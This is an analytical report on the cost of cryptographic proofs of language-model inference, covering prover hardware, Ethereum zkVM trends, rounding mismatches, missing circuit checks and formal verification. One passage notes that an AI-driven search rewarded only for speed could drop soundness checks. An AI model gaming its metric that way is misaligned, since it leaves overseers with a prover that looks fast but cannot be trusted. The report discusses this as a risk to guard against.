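Startups have promised proving chips since at least 2023, mainly for blockchains, which use proofs to verify batches of transactions. Fortune (2023) reported that Fabric Cryptography had raised $6 million for a "verifiable processing unit". SecurityWeek's *Fabric Cryptography Raises $33 Million for VPU Chip* reported a later round of $33 million. Clarke, in *Fabric Cryptography raises US$33 million for security chips*, wrote that the first chip was due later in 2024. Around June 2025, the company's event page *Custom Hardware for Cryptography* still described it as producing its first generation.

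Cysic has also fallen behind its plans. It started with FPGAs and called a proving chip its "end goal" in The Block's *Polychain leads ZK chip startup Cysic's $6 million raise*. An early Cysic roadmap scheduled its chip products for 2025, and a later one for 2026. In April 2026, the company released proving software called Venus and described the custom chip design as "preliminary" in its press release, Digital Journal's *ZK Prover Code "Venus" Released to Dramatically Reduce L2 Fees*. The FPGA version of Venus handles field arithmetic, NTTs and Merkle trees, which a hash-based AI prover could use, but its listed functions don't include sumchecks or lookups.

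Two other companies postponed custom chips. Irreducible raised $24 million to sell proofs generated on FPGAs, according to The Block's *Paradigm co-leads $24 million Series A for ZKP infrastructure startup Irreducible*. Polygon Labs credits Irreducible's machines with speeding up proofs for one of Polygon's blockchains. Ingonyama raised $21 million and started with GPU software, with chips as a longer-term goal, according to Blockworks' *ZK tech startup Ingonyama secures $21M in seed funding*. Xia and colleagues used Ingonyama's software library for some of their measurements.

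Intel has shown that a large company can build a cryptographic accelerator. Its Heracles chip computes on encrypted data, which is a different task from proving but also relies on modular arithmetic and NTTs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it* reports speeds 1,074 to 5,547 times those of a 24-core server processor. The advantage over a GPU is probably much smaller. Heracles does about 9.8 trillion modular operations per second. Xia and colleagues measured about 19 trillion integer instructions per second on an A100, a GPU from 2020. If a modular multiplication takes five or six instructions, the A100 can do 3 to 4 trillion per second, so Heracles would be only about three times as fast at that operation.

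### Time and money

Fabric began in 2022 and was still producing its first chip about three years later. Even a finished test chip can be far from a product. Bolt Graphics, a graphics processor startup, has sent a test design to the factory but does not plan to start volume production until the last quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bolt Graphics tapes out its first Zeus GPU test chip*. A proving chip begun in 2027 might therefore arrive in 2030 or later.

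Proof systems can change completely in that time. A team that began designing a chip in late 2023 would probably have chosen 256-bit fields and elliptic curves, which neither Sable nor FlashProve uses. Xia and colleagues warn that a chip for one generation of proof systems may be obsolete before it ships, and they favour programmable designs or existing AI chips. Designers can't easily settle on one basic operation either. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (2026) found that neither NTTs nor sumchecks were always better under equal memory budgets.

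The chip must also earn back its development cost. If that cost is roughly Fabric's 39 million dollars, and the chip cuts the price of a Sable proof by 90%, from 6.4 to 0.64 cents, it would need to make about 680 million proofs to break even, before any manufacturing costs. A service that proves one in 1,000 requests would take almost two years to reach that number at a billion requests a day, and nearly 1,900 years at a million a day. Spot checks at low rates therefore give chipmakers little reason to build for AI proofs, unless many providers share the same chip or blockchains pay for most of it.

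### Memory and factory capacity

A fast chip doesn't help if the proof doesn't fit in its memory. In Xia and colleagues' tests, provers ran out of memory before data movement slowed them much. In the same tests, one VeriLoRA fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model at 2,048 tokens took up to 56 GB, which would not fit in Heracles's 48 GB. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB over the whole step and fits on one card only because it handles one layer at a time.

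Larger memories are one way new GPUs could help provers more than models. Rubin has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB for the H100. With more memory, Sable would have to recompute less of its witness.

The maker of a custom chip would have to compete with AI chipmakers for the same kind of memory. Rubin uses high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Heracles also uses high-bandwidth memory, and Fabric's chief executive told Fierce Electronics that Fabric's chip would use an advanced process at a Taiwanese manufacturer (*Fabric's VPU for crypto acceleration to be produced next year, CEO says*). A startup that orders a few thousand chips has little bargaining power against a customer that orders millions. The startup could choose an older process, as Bolt did for its 12-nanometre test chip, but would give up some of the speed and efficiency that justified a custom chip.

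Providers can avoid that competition by proving on GPUs they already own. Once newer cards take over serving, older ones such as the H100 could make the proofs. An H100 multiplies 8-bit integers eight times as fast as Rubin does natively, and proofs for audits don't have to be made immediately. The overhead in GPU time would rise, since a slower card would be proving what a faster one had served, but the overhead in money might fall.

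### Xia and colleagues' roadmap

Most of the near-term work on Xia and colleagues' roadmap needs no new chips. It includes moving field arithmetic onto tensor cores, proving repeated layers in batches, and combining the many openings of a model's fixed weights into a few larger ones. Xia and colleagues also want shared benchmarks that use real AI models, so that hardware designers can see which operations matter.

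For the medium term, they propose number formats that suit both the model and the prover. If a provider served the model in such a format, ordinary serving would produce most of the witness. They cite evidence that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. They also propose splitting a proof among different kinds of chips, and committing to training steps as they happen while proving only some of them later.

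One long-term proposal is a network card that commits to data as it passes between GPUs, which could also help monitor training. Xia and colleagues know of no published design for such a card. The other is to design proving circuits together with AI chips, but these would take up silicon that could otherwise run models. NVIDIA gave up most of Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit integer speed for faster 4-bit arithmetic, so it probably won't make room for proving circuits until large customers ask for them.

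## Is there good reason to expect the decline to continue?

If new chips speed up models at least as much as provers, any further fall in the overhead has to come from better provers. People who expect further improvement usually argue that the computation needed for a proof has fallen sharply every year, through many separate ideas, so the next few years should resemble the last few.

The overhead for language models has recently fallen by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5 a year. At that rate, it would fall from about 80 to below 10 between spring 2028 and early 2029, and to 0.1 between 2031 and 2034. Even at the slower rate, it would be below 0.01 after ten years. But a provider that proves a reply later usually has to run the model again, and that alone takes more than 0.01 times the original work. The decline must therefore slow eventually, and it matters whether that happens above or below 10.

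The record for language models is too short to show whether the decline will continue, since it contains only one large improvement. The record is better for proofs of Ethereum blocks, where many teams work on the same task and a public site, Ethproofs, tracks their results.

### The cost of proving an Ethereum block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds. Thousands of computers called validators check each block by running its transactions again. They could instead check a proof that the transactions were run correctly. The provers for this task are zkVMs, which accept ordinary programs rather than requiring a circuit written for each task, so they can run Ethereum's existing software.

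Proving an Ethereum block cost about $1.69 in early 2025 and less than four cents by the end of that year. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), written for the Ethereum Foundation, reports a 45-fold fall, which agrees with these figures. Proving time fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds over the same nine months, but that is weaker evidence of progress because a team can cut proving time by adding GPUs. By September 2026, some configurations could prove a block for about half a cent.

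The decline has already slowed. The cost per block fell 45-fold in the first nine months and about 8-fold in the next nine. The slowdown may be sharper, because the latest figure, half a cent, comes from the cheapest configurations. But the cost per block can understate progress, because the amount of computation in a block varies and Ethereum plans to let blocks hold more.

The Foundation set targets for these provers in July 2025. Gold (2025) gave the reasons for most of them in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, and Kadianakis reported on progress in December.

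| Target | Reason | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of blocks proved within 10 seconds | A new block comes every 12 seconds, and data takes about 1.5 seconds to spread | Met |
| Hardware costing at most $100,000 | Running a validator already required a deposit of about $80,000 | Met |
| Power of at most 10 kilowatts | Most homes can supply this much, so individuals could run provers | Met |
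| 128-bit security, with 100 bits accepted at first | A forged proof could create money from nothing | Due by the end of 2026, now without unproven assumptions |
| Proofs of at most 300 KiB | Proofs must spread quickly across the network | Due by the end of 2026 |

Kadianakis credits the zkVM teams as a group with meeting the speed target on the target hardware, but does not name the teams that met it. Earlier results from two companies show how much faster proving had to become. The textbook chapter *Frontiers and Open Problems* reports that RISC Zero cut its proving time per block from 35 minutes to 44 seconds with a new version in April 2025. Succinct then proved 93% of 10,000 blocks in under 12 seconds with 200 gaming GPUs, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*.

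In CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin praises real-time ZK proving milestone, but urges caution*, Buterin pointed out that Succinct's system drew about 100 kilowatts and that the result covered average blocks, not the worst ones. By December the provers needed a tenth of that power. The 99% target still leaves out the slowest blocks, including any that an attacker designs to be hard to prove.

Language models have an advantage here because the work needed for a proof depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on its content. Solberg timed Sable at 92.3 seconds on ordinary English and 92.5 seconds on random tokens.

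### Where the savings came from

Neither Gold nor Kadianakis divides the 45-fold fall among its causes, but other evidence gives a rough idea of which mattered most.

Smaller fields probably contributed little to the decline, because the systems Solberg cites for the move to 31-bit fields date from 2024, before the Ethereum cost figures begin.

Newer GPUs can't explain most of the decline either, since the ordinary cores that provers depend on improve slowly. Lower rental prices may have reduced the cost in dollars, but they would not have cut power use from 100 kilowatts to 10.

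That leaves better protocols and software. Succinct rebuilt its prover around sumcheck-style methods. Several teams also use precompiles, which are special circuits for common operations such as hashing and checking signatures. *Frontiers and Open Problems* puts the speed-up from Succinct's precompiles at 5 to 10 times for the operations they cover. Checking memory with random challenges instead of hashing inside the proof makes memory-heavy programs at least 10 times faster to prove. These speed-ups can't simply be multiplied together, because each applies to only part of a block.

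Such gains are encouraging for language models because they reduce the overhead as well as the price. But a team can replace a slow method with a fast one only once, so later gains need new ideas.

Solberg's records for Sable list the effect of each software change. Removing delays in which the GPU waited for the main processor cut the time for an eight-layer test proof from about 23 seconds to 16. Recording the GPU's commands for one layer and replaying them for the others cut the full 64-layer proof from 133 seconds to 106. Later changes, mainly to how the prover rebuilds its witness for openings, cut it from 108 seconds to 92. Together, these speedups come to a little more than a factor of two.

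Per token and parameter, Sable's 4,096-token proof is about 44 times as fast as zkLLM's. If the larger number of GPU cores accounts for a factor of 3.5 and tuning for another 2, a factor of about 6 remains. That would have to come from the smaller field, the hash-based commitment, the other protocol changes, and Sable not hiding the weights. This split is approximate, since zkLLM's developers tuned their code too.

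### What carries over to language models

The blockchain industry has funded much of the research that AI provers use. By August 2025, Succinct's marketplace for proofs had fulfilled more than five million requests, according to Blockworks' *ZK proofs hitting escape velocity*. Researchers with ties to Succinct and StarkWare, another blockchain proof company, also co-wrote Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which introduced FlashProve.

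However, AI provers may already have most of the improvements that blockchain work can currently offer. Sable uses the small fields, lookups and hash-based commitments that blockchain provers made popular. Solberg compared three of its basic operations with those in Succinct's GPU library. Sable encoded a set of columns in 6.1 milliseconds, while the library took 10.2. Sable was slower at a simple sumcheck, taking 1.50 milliseconds to the library's 1.17, although only Sable's time included computing the random challenges. For lookups, Sable was slightly faster on large inputs but less than half as fast on small ones. Solberg concluded that no library he tested would speed up the prover as a whole.

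The sudden improvement in late 2026 therefore looks partly like AI provers catching up with blockchain provers. Once they have caught up, they can improve further only through advances in the methods they share with blockchain provers and in methods specific to AI.

Block provers also had more unnecessary work to remove. A zkVM proves each instruction of a simulated processor, including every memory access, even when the calculation is simple. Precompiles avoid much of this work. For the matrix products in a language model, Thaler found a way in 2013 to prove the result with little extra computation. AI proving had an improvement similar to precompiles in 2024, when zkLLM replaced general-purpose circuits with sumchecks, so that improvement can't be repeated.

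Even now, block provers are not clearly ahead of FlashProve. *Frontiers and Open Problems* puts the overhead of current zkVMs at 100 to 1,000 and their near-term target at 10. FlashProve's overhead for processing a known text is already 72 to 94. These figures come from different kinds of computation and hardware, but comparing them shows that the 45-fold fall in the cost of block proofs is not evidence that any prover can reach an overhead below 10.

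Some blockchain research will help with other problems. Kadianakis names two newer techniques, WHIR and JaggedPCS, as ways to reach the Foundation's goals for security and proof size. WHIR lets the verifier check fewer positions in a commitment, which would make AI proofs smaller and quicker to check but would do less to reduce the prover's GPU time.

Binary fields, in which a single bit can be a field element, could reduce proving work even more for some tasks. *Frontiers and Open Problems* estimates that they cut the number of constraints for one common hash function from about 25,000 to 5,000. But they help less with ordinary integer arithmetic, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Irreducible, the company that led their development, shelved its first general design in September 2025 for a simpler one. The new system did not yet offer zero knowledge when it launched.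 A company needs that property to keep its model's weights secret, though blockchains can often do without it because their transactions are public.

Priorities have shifted too. In December 2025, Kadianakis declared the performance sprint over and asked teams to work on security. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* links this shift to the failure of mathematical assumptions behind many provers. Costs kept falling in 2026, so teams can evidently keep competing without the Foundation's push, but the fastest gains came while everyone was working toward a common speed target. AI provers have no comparable target, and Ticong reports that FlashProve's public repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

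Another large improvement is still possible. *Frontiers and Open Problems* says that the field seemed settled in 2020, shortly before lookups, folding (a method for combining many claims), and binary fields opened new possibilities. This is a good reason to expect more ideas, but we can't predict when the next one will come or how much it will help. Because progress depends on such ideas, a smooth yearly rate is too precise a description of it.

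### How much tuning is left

Solberg's cost model gives a rough limit on how far software improvements could speed up Sable. Before building the prover, he counted the operations its protocol needs and estimated how long a GPU would take to do them. For a 4,096-token text, the model's central estimate for Sable's GPU is 37.7 seconds. The actual prover takes about 2.5 times the estimate at that length and about 1.6 times the estimate for 16,384 tokens.

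An implementation that matched the estimate would reduce the overhead relative to batched serving from about 74 to about 30 for a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply. The model is accurate only to within a factor of two, but even at the optimistic end the overhead would be about 15. To get below 10 for such a request, Sable would need a protocol that requires less work, such as one that commits to fewer numbers.

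Some of the remaining delay comes from the roughly 3,800 tiny sumcheck rounds that Sable runs per layer in the shorter proof. Each round takes 12 to 18 microseconds, however little data it handles. The large rounds of Sable's lookup proofs already use 83 to 88% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, which leaves little to gain there.

### AI as the researcher

A newer reason to expect progress is that AI systems can do the research themselves. According to ENTER.CO, Anthropic says Claude produced FlashProve's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Ticong describes a smaller role for Claude, helping to optimise the verification software. ENTER.CO gives no figure for how much of FlashProve's speed came from Claude. The team also included Alessandro Chiesa and Giacomo Fenzi, two of the designers of WHIR, so FlashProve is better evidence of what AI can do with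 leading experts than on its own.

Claude's work on breaking cryptography gives a clearer view of its abilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), judged the HAWK result very meaningful but found no wildly new mathematics. He also noted that the team was not a large group of specialists carefully steering the model. That was in July 2026, and newer models may do better. Even without new mathematics, recombining known techniques may be enough to improve provers, since Sable and FlashProve consist largely of known parts.

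Prover speed is also well suited to automated search, because a program can measure it without human judgement. An AI system can change the code, time a proof on a fixed GPU, and keep the change if the proof is faster. Trying many variants is useful because changes can have unexpected effects, as Solberg's record shows. Limiting the memory that each GPU thread could use was meant to help, but doubled the data that spilled into slower storage. Compiling the witness code made that step 20% faster but the whole proof slower. At about 16 seconds for an eight-layer test, one GPU could time roughly 5,000 variants a day, not counting the time to compile them. However, repeated runs differ by up to 2%, so the search would have to time small improvements several times to distinguish them from noise.

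A search that rewards only speed could also produce an unsafe prover, because leaving out a check is an easy way to save time. The risk depends on what the search is allowed to change. When Solberg added the replay of GPU commands, the new prover produced the same bytes as the old one, so the change could not have affected soundness. A program can test for identical output automatically. If the verifier stays the same, even a prover that produces different proofs can't make false statements easier to prove. It could still leak secret weights, because zero knowledge depends on how the prover hides its data.

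The larger savings require changing the protocol, and therefore the verifier, so someone has to prove that the new version is still sound. Computer-checked proofs can do much of this. FlashProve includes a slow verifier written in Lean, and Help Net Security reports that the team proved it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast C++ verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. People still have to read the Lean statements to confirm they express the intended guarantee.

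Checking a cryptographic result can take longer than finding it. Claude found the main idea for its AES attack within about three days, according to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, but Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating the attack and preparing the paper. AI could therefore find faster proof protocols well before anyone is ready to rely on them, though a new protocol might need less human checking than the AES attack did if it had Lean proofs from the start.

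Small teams can already build on one another's work quickly. Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next, which has its own GPU provers and 28 Lean modules, in the same month as FlashProve. FlashProve-Next reduces the work mainly through spot checks, so it doesn't show that proving the whole computation now takes less work.

Proving a model's output takes at least as much computation as running the model. Proving now takes far more than this minimum, but no known mathematical barrier would stop the overhead, the ratio of proving computation to running computation, from falling below 10. However, AI research can also make the models themselves more efficient to run, and providers have more to gain from that because they run the model for every reply and prove few or none. If AI made proving ten times more efficient and running five times more efficient, the overhead would fall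 only by half.

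## What could slow the decline or reverse it?

A faster prover helps only if providers serve the same version of the model that it proves. Most don't, because language models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, while proofs use exact arithmetic.

### Rounding

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits each long sum among many threads, and the split depends on the software and on the other requests in the batch. The same model can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same prompt. If two candidate words score almost equally, the difference can change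 which one ranks first, and the model then computes every later word from a different text.

An integer model always gives the same result for the same input, but it rounds differently from the floating-point original. According to Solberg, the most likely next token in FlashProve's integer model differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If 6.8% of tokens differed independently, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match completely. A model's own replies are probably easier to predict than Wikipedia, but even if only 1% of tokens differed, a 500-token reply would match less than 1% of the time.

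Unsurprisingly, then, none of the 192 ordinary replies in Ticong's report matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. Exact matching would also fail between two ordinary versions of a model. In Solberg's tests, the 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point versions of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed at 4.5% of positions.

For a closed model, the mismatch also threatens secrecy. Song points out that a provider can't prove a reply when the two versions disagree on it, and that each failure depends on hidden values inside the model. Over enough requests, the pattern of failures would reveal information that a zero-knowledge proof is supposed to hide.

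### Accepting approximate matches

FlashProve has a looser policy for replies that an ordinary engine has already generated. It checks every token but accepts some that the integer model doesn't rank first, if they stay within set limits. Ticong notes that passing this check doesn't establish how the text was generated.

A provider could exploit this by writing its replies with a cheaper model and running the committed model only on the replies an auditor picks. Under the exact policy, the cheaper model would have to choose the same token as the committed model every time, so the customer would lose nothing. Under the looser policy, the cheaper model could choose different tokens and still pass, as long as they fell within the limits. An attacker could also change a word where the committed model gave two answers almost equal probability. Tighter limits leave less room for such changes but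 reject more replies from honest providers.

Song's design applies the tolerance to single operations instead of words. The prover takes the inputs the engine recorded for an operation, recomputes the result, and checks that the engine's result differs by no more than rounding allows. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, errors don't build up from layer to layer. No honest result fell outside the limits when Song tested them on about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows from other operations, from five models.

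This approach also lets providers cheat by skipping some of the computation. Attention gives many earlier tokens so little weight that skipping them changes the result no more than rounding does. On a 4-billion-parameter model, Song estimates that a provider who knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 12–15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. If the engine also records the total from which attention computes its weights, the possible savings fall to 6–8% at the shorter length and 19–37% at the longer ones.

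By default, a provider can skip just under half of the work. Lowering that share to a tenth means checking 2,073 samples instead of 315, which Song estimates would take about 6.6 times as much proving. A low overhead for an approximate proof therefore means little unless the provider also states what the proof tolerates.

### Serving the integer model

A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the same integer model it proves. Solberg compared three versions of Qwen2.5-32B on a set of Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2), a general knowledge test (MMLU), and a school mathematics test (GSM8K). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The speeds are for 32 simultaneous requests, each with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, and include prompt processing time.

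| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K | Reply tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 5.15 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 196 |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.19 | 83.0% | 88.4% | 366 |
| Sable's integer model | 5.58 | 81.8% | 88.0% | 213 |

The integer model loses some quality, but better calibration can recover part of it. For two newer Qwen3 models, Solberg changed how the integer version divides precision between two inputs to attention. This raised their MMLU scores by 2.6 and 3.0 percentage points without adding proving work. The integer versions still score 1.4 to 1.7 points below the 16-bit originals on the two tests.

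Some of the remaining accuracy loss comes from a change in how the model answers. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and it got fewer of those answers right. A provider would have to test the integer model as a new product.

Speed is a more serious problem for spot checks. The integer model needs 72% more GPU time than 8-bit floating point for the same replies. This applies even to replies that nobody asks the provider to prove, so it exceeds the 10% budget for spot checks before the provider makes any proofs. The slowdown matters much less for proving every reply, where the limit is 10 times the cost of serving.

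Part of the slowdown comes from Solberg's serving software, which processes only two prompts at a time and uses an older program for matrix multiplication. Excluding prompt processing, the integer model generates tokens at 79% of the 8-bit floating-point speed, which adds about 27% to the GPU time. The gap could be wider on the newest GPUs, which lack most of the fast 8-bit integer arithmetic of earlier ones. A provider could offer the integer model as a separate service at a higher price. Labs could also train models for a number format that suits both serving and proving, but they would need enough demand for proofs to justify it.

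### Missing checks

A prover can also be fast because it leaves out a necessary check. Cryptographers call a proof system's list of required equations a circuit, and a circuit is under-constrained if false values can satisfy all its equations.

Suppose a step multiplies a number by 4, the result must lie between 0 and 50, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. If the input is 30, the true result is 120, which is out of range, so an honest prover has to stop. But 120 is 19 modulo 101, so a circuit that checks only the equation and the range of the result would accept 19 as four times 30. To prevent this, the circuit must also check that the input is at most 12.

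Solberg found the same kind of gap in Sable during development. A random search produced false values that passed, and he added a bound on the input to exclude them. Normal use would not have exposed the problem, because honest proofs still pass when a check is missing. Benchmarks don't expose it either, and a prover with fewer checks may score better because it has less to do. The public zkLLM code, which accepts proofs for altered weights, had been a standard point of comparison for two years.

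Small changes to a proof system can make it accept false results. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a router decides which experts receive each token. Sable allows the router's scores to shift by at most 14 binary places, and Solberg shows that a limit of 15 would let a forged score pass. In another test, a slightly simpler form of one inequality would have let a cheating prover change every word that a small model generated.

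Repairing a gap can take little computation. Sable's soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this for an open model, but the provider of a closed model would have to prove it. Solberg hasn't built that proof, which would be needed once per model, but estimates that it would take about 33 billion lookups. That is less than 5% of the lookups in a single proof for a 16,384-token text.

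### Proximity gaps

Hash-based proofs such as Sable's also depend on results about error-correcting codes, whose redundancy lets a few random checks expose false data. Checking every column separately would take far too much work, so the prover combines many columns using random multipliers and proves that the combination is close to a valid encoding. This is safe only if a column that is far from valid almost always makes the combination far from valid too. Theorems called proximity gaps guarantee this.

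The verifier can open fewer positions when there is a stronger guarantee that each check will catch a false encoding. At Sable's level of redundancy, an optimistic conjecture would have let designers assume that a false encoding passes each check with a probability of about 1/2. Proven results support only a figure of about 0.71, the square root of 1/2. Sable adds a small safety margin, using 0.717, and opens 153 positions, so the probability that a false encoding passes every check is 0.717<sup>153</sup>, or about 2<sup>−73</sup>. The prover must also compute about a billion hashes for every attempt, which provides the other 30 bits of Sable's security level. Under the conjecture, about 74 positions would have been enough.

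In late 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) showed that several versions of the conjecture are false, including those behind the widely used FRI method and the newer WHIR. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* reports that six related papers appeared within a short period and that commentators quickly called them a huge blow to hash-based proofs.

The counterexamples affect the most optimistic settings. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gives a simple counterexample for the kind of code that Sable uses, but it works only near the theoretical limit of what the code can correct. The settings between that region and the proven one remain uncertain.

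Sable already relies on the proven bound, so the disproof doesn't weaken it. Solberg acknowledges that its proof combines several known theorems in a way that no published theorem covers exactly, but this part of the argument has a margin of about a factor of 2^60. Song uses an even more cautious bound in the fastest version of FlashProve-Next. Outsiders can't tell whether Attestable's much smaller proofs depend on the disproved conjecture.

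A prover that relied on the conjecture would mainly produce smaller proofs. In Sable's 135 MiB proof, the values at the opened positions take up 76 MiB, so opening half as many positions would save about 38 MiB. Proving time would fall only a little, because the prover has to encode and hash all of the data however few positions the verifier opens.

Designers can shorten proofs again by adding redundancy, which makes each check more likely to expose a false encoding but gives the prover more to encode and hash. In Sable, the passes that include this work take a little over a third of the proving time. Doubling the encoding and hashing would therefore add about a third to the proving time at most.

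New theorems could recover some of what the field lost. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proves the strongest kind of guarantee for codes built on random points, but provers use regularly spaced points because fast encoding depends on them. *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius* (Chai and Fan, 2026) offers proofs half the size with regularly spaced points, but its result holds unconditionally only for a restricted class of cheating data.

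### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve commitments that zkLLM and many other provers use. A cheating prover could then open a commitment to values other than those it had fixed, and so prove false statements. Proofs that someone checked before such a machine existed would still be good evidence, but new ones would be worthless.

Sable and FlashProve use hashes, which resist quantum attack much better than curves do. The best general quantum attack reduces the number of tries needed to its square root, so forging a Sable proof would take roughly 2<sup>52</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>103</sup>. At a million steps a second, one machine would need more than a century. A larger safety margin would require more opened positions and larger random challenges, which would add to the proving work. But the move from curves to hashes made provers faster as well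 as safer.

Some researchers build commitments from lattice problems instead, partly because they expect these problems to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic reported that the attack did not affect any production systems.

The attack applies to one signature scheme, not to lattice-based proof systems, and it doesn't affect Sable or FlashProve. But it is a reason to be cautious about expecting the next large speed-up to come from lattices, because a better attack might force a fast new system to use larger settings.

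### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification in a language such as Lean can remove many of these doubts. FlashProve's developers used it to verify soundness and zero knowledge, and others have applied it to circuits. A project on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, proves that only the correct result can satisfy the equations that Succinct's prover enforces for each processor instruction. Such a theorem rules out under-constrained circuits for the instructions it covers.

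AI has made this work much faster. Succinct developed VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based provers for about 3% more proving time. Its security rests on 30 pages of arguments that nobody had peer-reviewed, so the team used Claude to translate the main theorems into Lean. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that this took one to two times as much human time as writing the paper, while ten times is common even for experts. The translation also exposed an error in the paper, which described one protocol as hiding its secrets perfectly when it does so only up to a statistical difference too small to matter in practice.

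Lean checks that a proof establishes the stated theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people meant to prove. According to Dalal, Claude sometimes turned "for every A there is a B" into "there is one B for every A", which is a different claim. It also defined cheating provers with less information than real ones would have. Lean would accept a correct proof about these weaker attackers, even though the system might still be open to stronger ones. People therefore have to read the definitions, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol, and Dalal recommends writing them by hand.

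The guarantee may also not cover the program people run. Help Net Security notes that FlashProve's prover has no formal tooling behind it. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights. FlashProve-Next includes 696 machine-checked definitions and theorems, but Song lists the proof that its fastest version is zero-knowledge as unfinished. The fastest version therefore does not yet have proven secrecy.

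Formal verification adds little or nothing to proving time. It can delay protocol changes, but if AI keeps reducing the work involved, the delay may shrink to weeks, which would hardly matter over ten years.

### How changing use affects the overhead

Even a secure prover that matches the served model has to keep up with changes in how people use models. Some raise the overhead, while others only increase the total amount of proving.

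The table uses the earlier formula for a request with a prompt and a reply. It assumes that proving a token takes 80 times as much GPU time as processing a prompt token, and generating a token takes 17 times as much. It ignores the extra work attention needs in longer texts.

| Request | Overhead | Tokens to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token prompt, 1,000-token reply | 8.9 | 2,000 |
| The same prompt with a 10,000-token reply | 5.1 | 11,000 |
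| A 10,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token reply | 33 | 11,000 |
| The same, with 9,000 prompt tokens already processed | 49 | 11,000 |
| The first request, with generation twice as efficient | 17 | 2,000 |

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, correspond to the second row. They make each proof much larger but reduce the overhead, because generating the text itself takes so much GPU time. A provider that can accept an overhead of 10 could therefore prove long replies more easily than short ones, if the prover can handle the length. If the provider keeps the reasoning secret, the proof must hide that text as well as the weights.

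Tool use often has the opposite effect. Search results and files enter the model as prompt tokens, which take little time to process. Providers also store the intermediate results for text they have already processed, so they don't process it again when the model continues.

A prover that starts afresh for each call loses the advantage of reusing stored results. Suppose an agent calls the model 20 times, and its history grows by 1,000 tokens each time. With reuse, the server processes about 20,000 tokens in total, while 20 separate proofs would cover 210,000. A single proof of the finished session would cover only 20,000, but a customer who wants to check one step before the agent acts on it can't wait for the session to end. The provider could instead prove the stored results once and reuse that proof, though each later proof would have to open the stored values it used.

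Tool results are another problem for the customer. Solberg notes that text the server inserts after the prompt counts as part of the verified input only if the customer can check where it came from.

Faster generation, as in the last row, also raises the overhead. A provider might use a small model to draft several tokens and have the large model check them all in one pass. Each reply would then take less GPU time to serve, but its proof would take as long as before.

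### Very long texts

Attention makes long texts slower to prove per token. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens each and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384. The total number of tokens is the same, so most of the extra 144 seconds must go to attention between tokens that are farther apart. The longer text adds about 258 billion token pairs, counting each pair once per head and layer, so the extra time works out to 0.56 nanoseconds per added pair.

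The model does 256 multiplications for each of these pairs. If the GPU did them as quickly as the model's other multiplications, proving a pair would take about 150 times as long as computing it. Sable's overhead for a 4,096-token text is about 50, so the overhead would rise as texts grew. By the same arithmetic, a 131,072-token text would take nearly four hours to prove, at an overhead of about 100.

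In Solberg's measurements, the overhead instead falls slightly, from 45 for the four short texts to 41 for the long one, because his serving software computes exact attention slowly. An ordinary provider would use faster software.

Memory imposes a stricter limit. In Solberg's tests, a 32,000-token text needed more than the GPU's 96 GB. Provers could split the work across several GPUs, and models would need less memory to prove if most of their layers attended only to nearby tokens. Solberg notes that some current models already do this, and it would remove most of the token pairs that Sable has to prove.

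### New architectures

A prover for one kind of model may not work for the next. FlashProve handles only mixture-of-experts models, according to Infobae. To extend Sable from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Solberg had to write new equations for an extra normalisation step and for the router, and then show that none of them could wrap around the modulus. The router limit of 14 comes from this work. With each such change, the team could leave out a check, and it also has to extend the Lean proofs if it wants formal guarantees.

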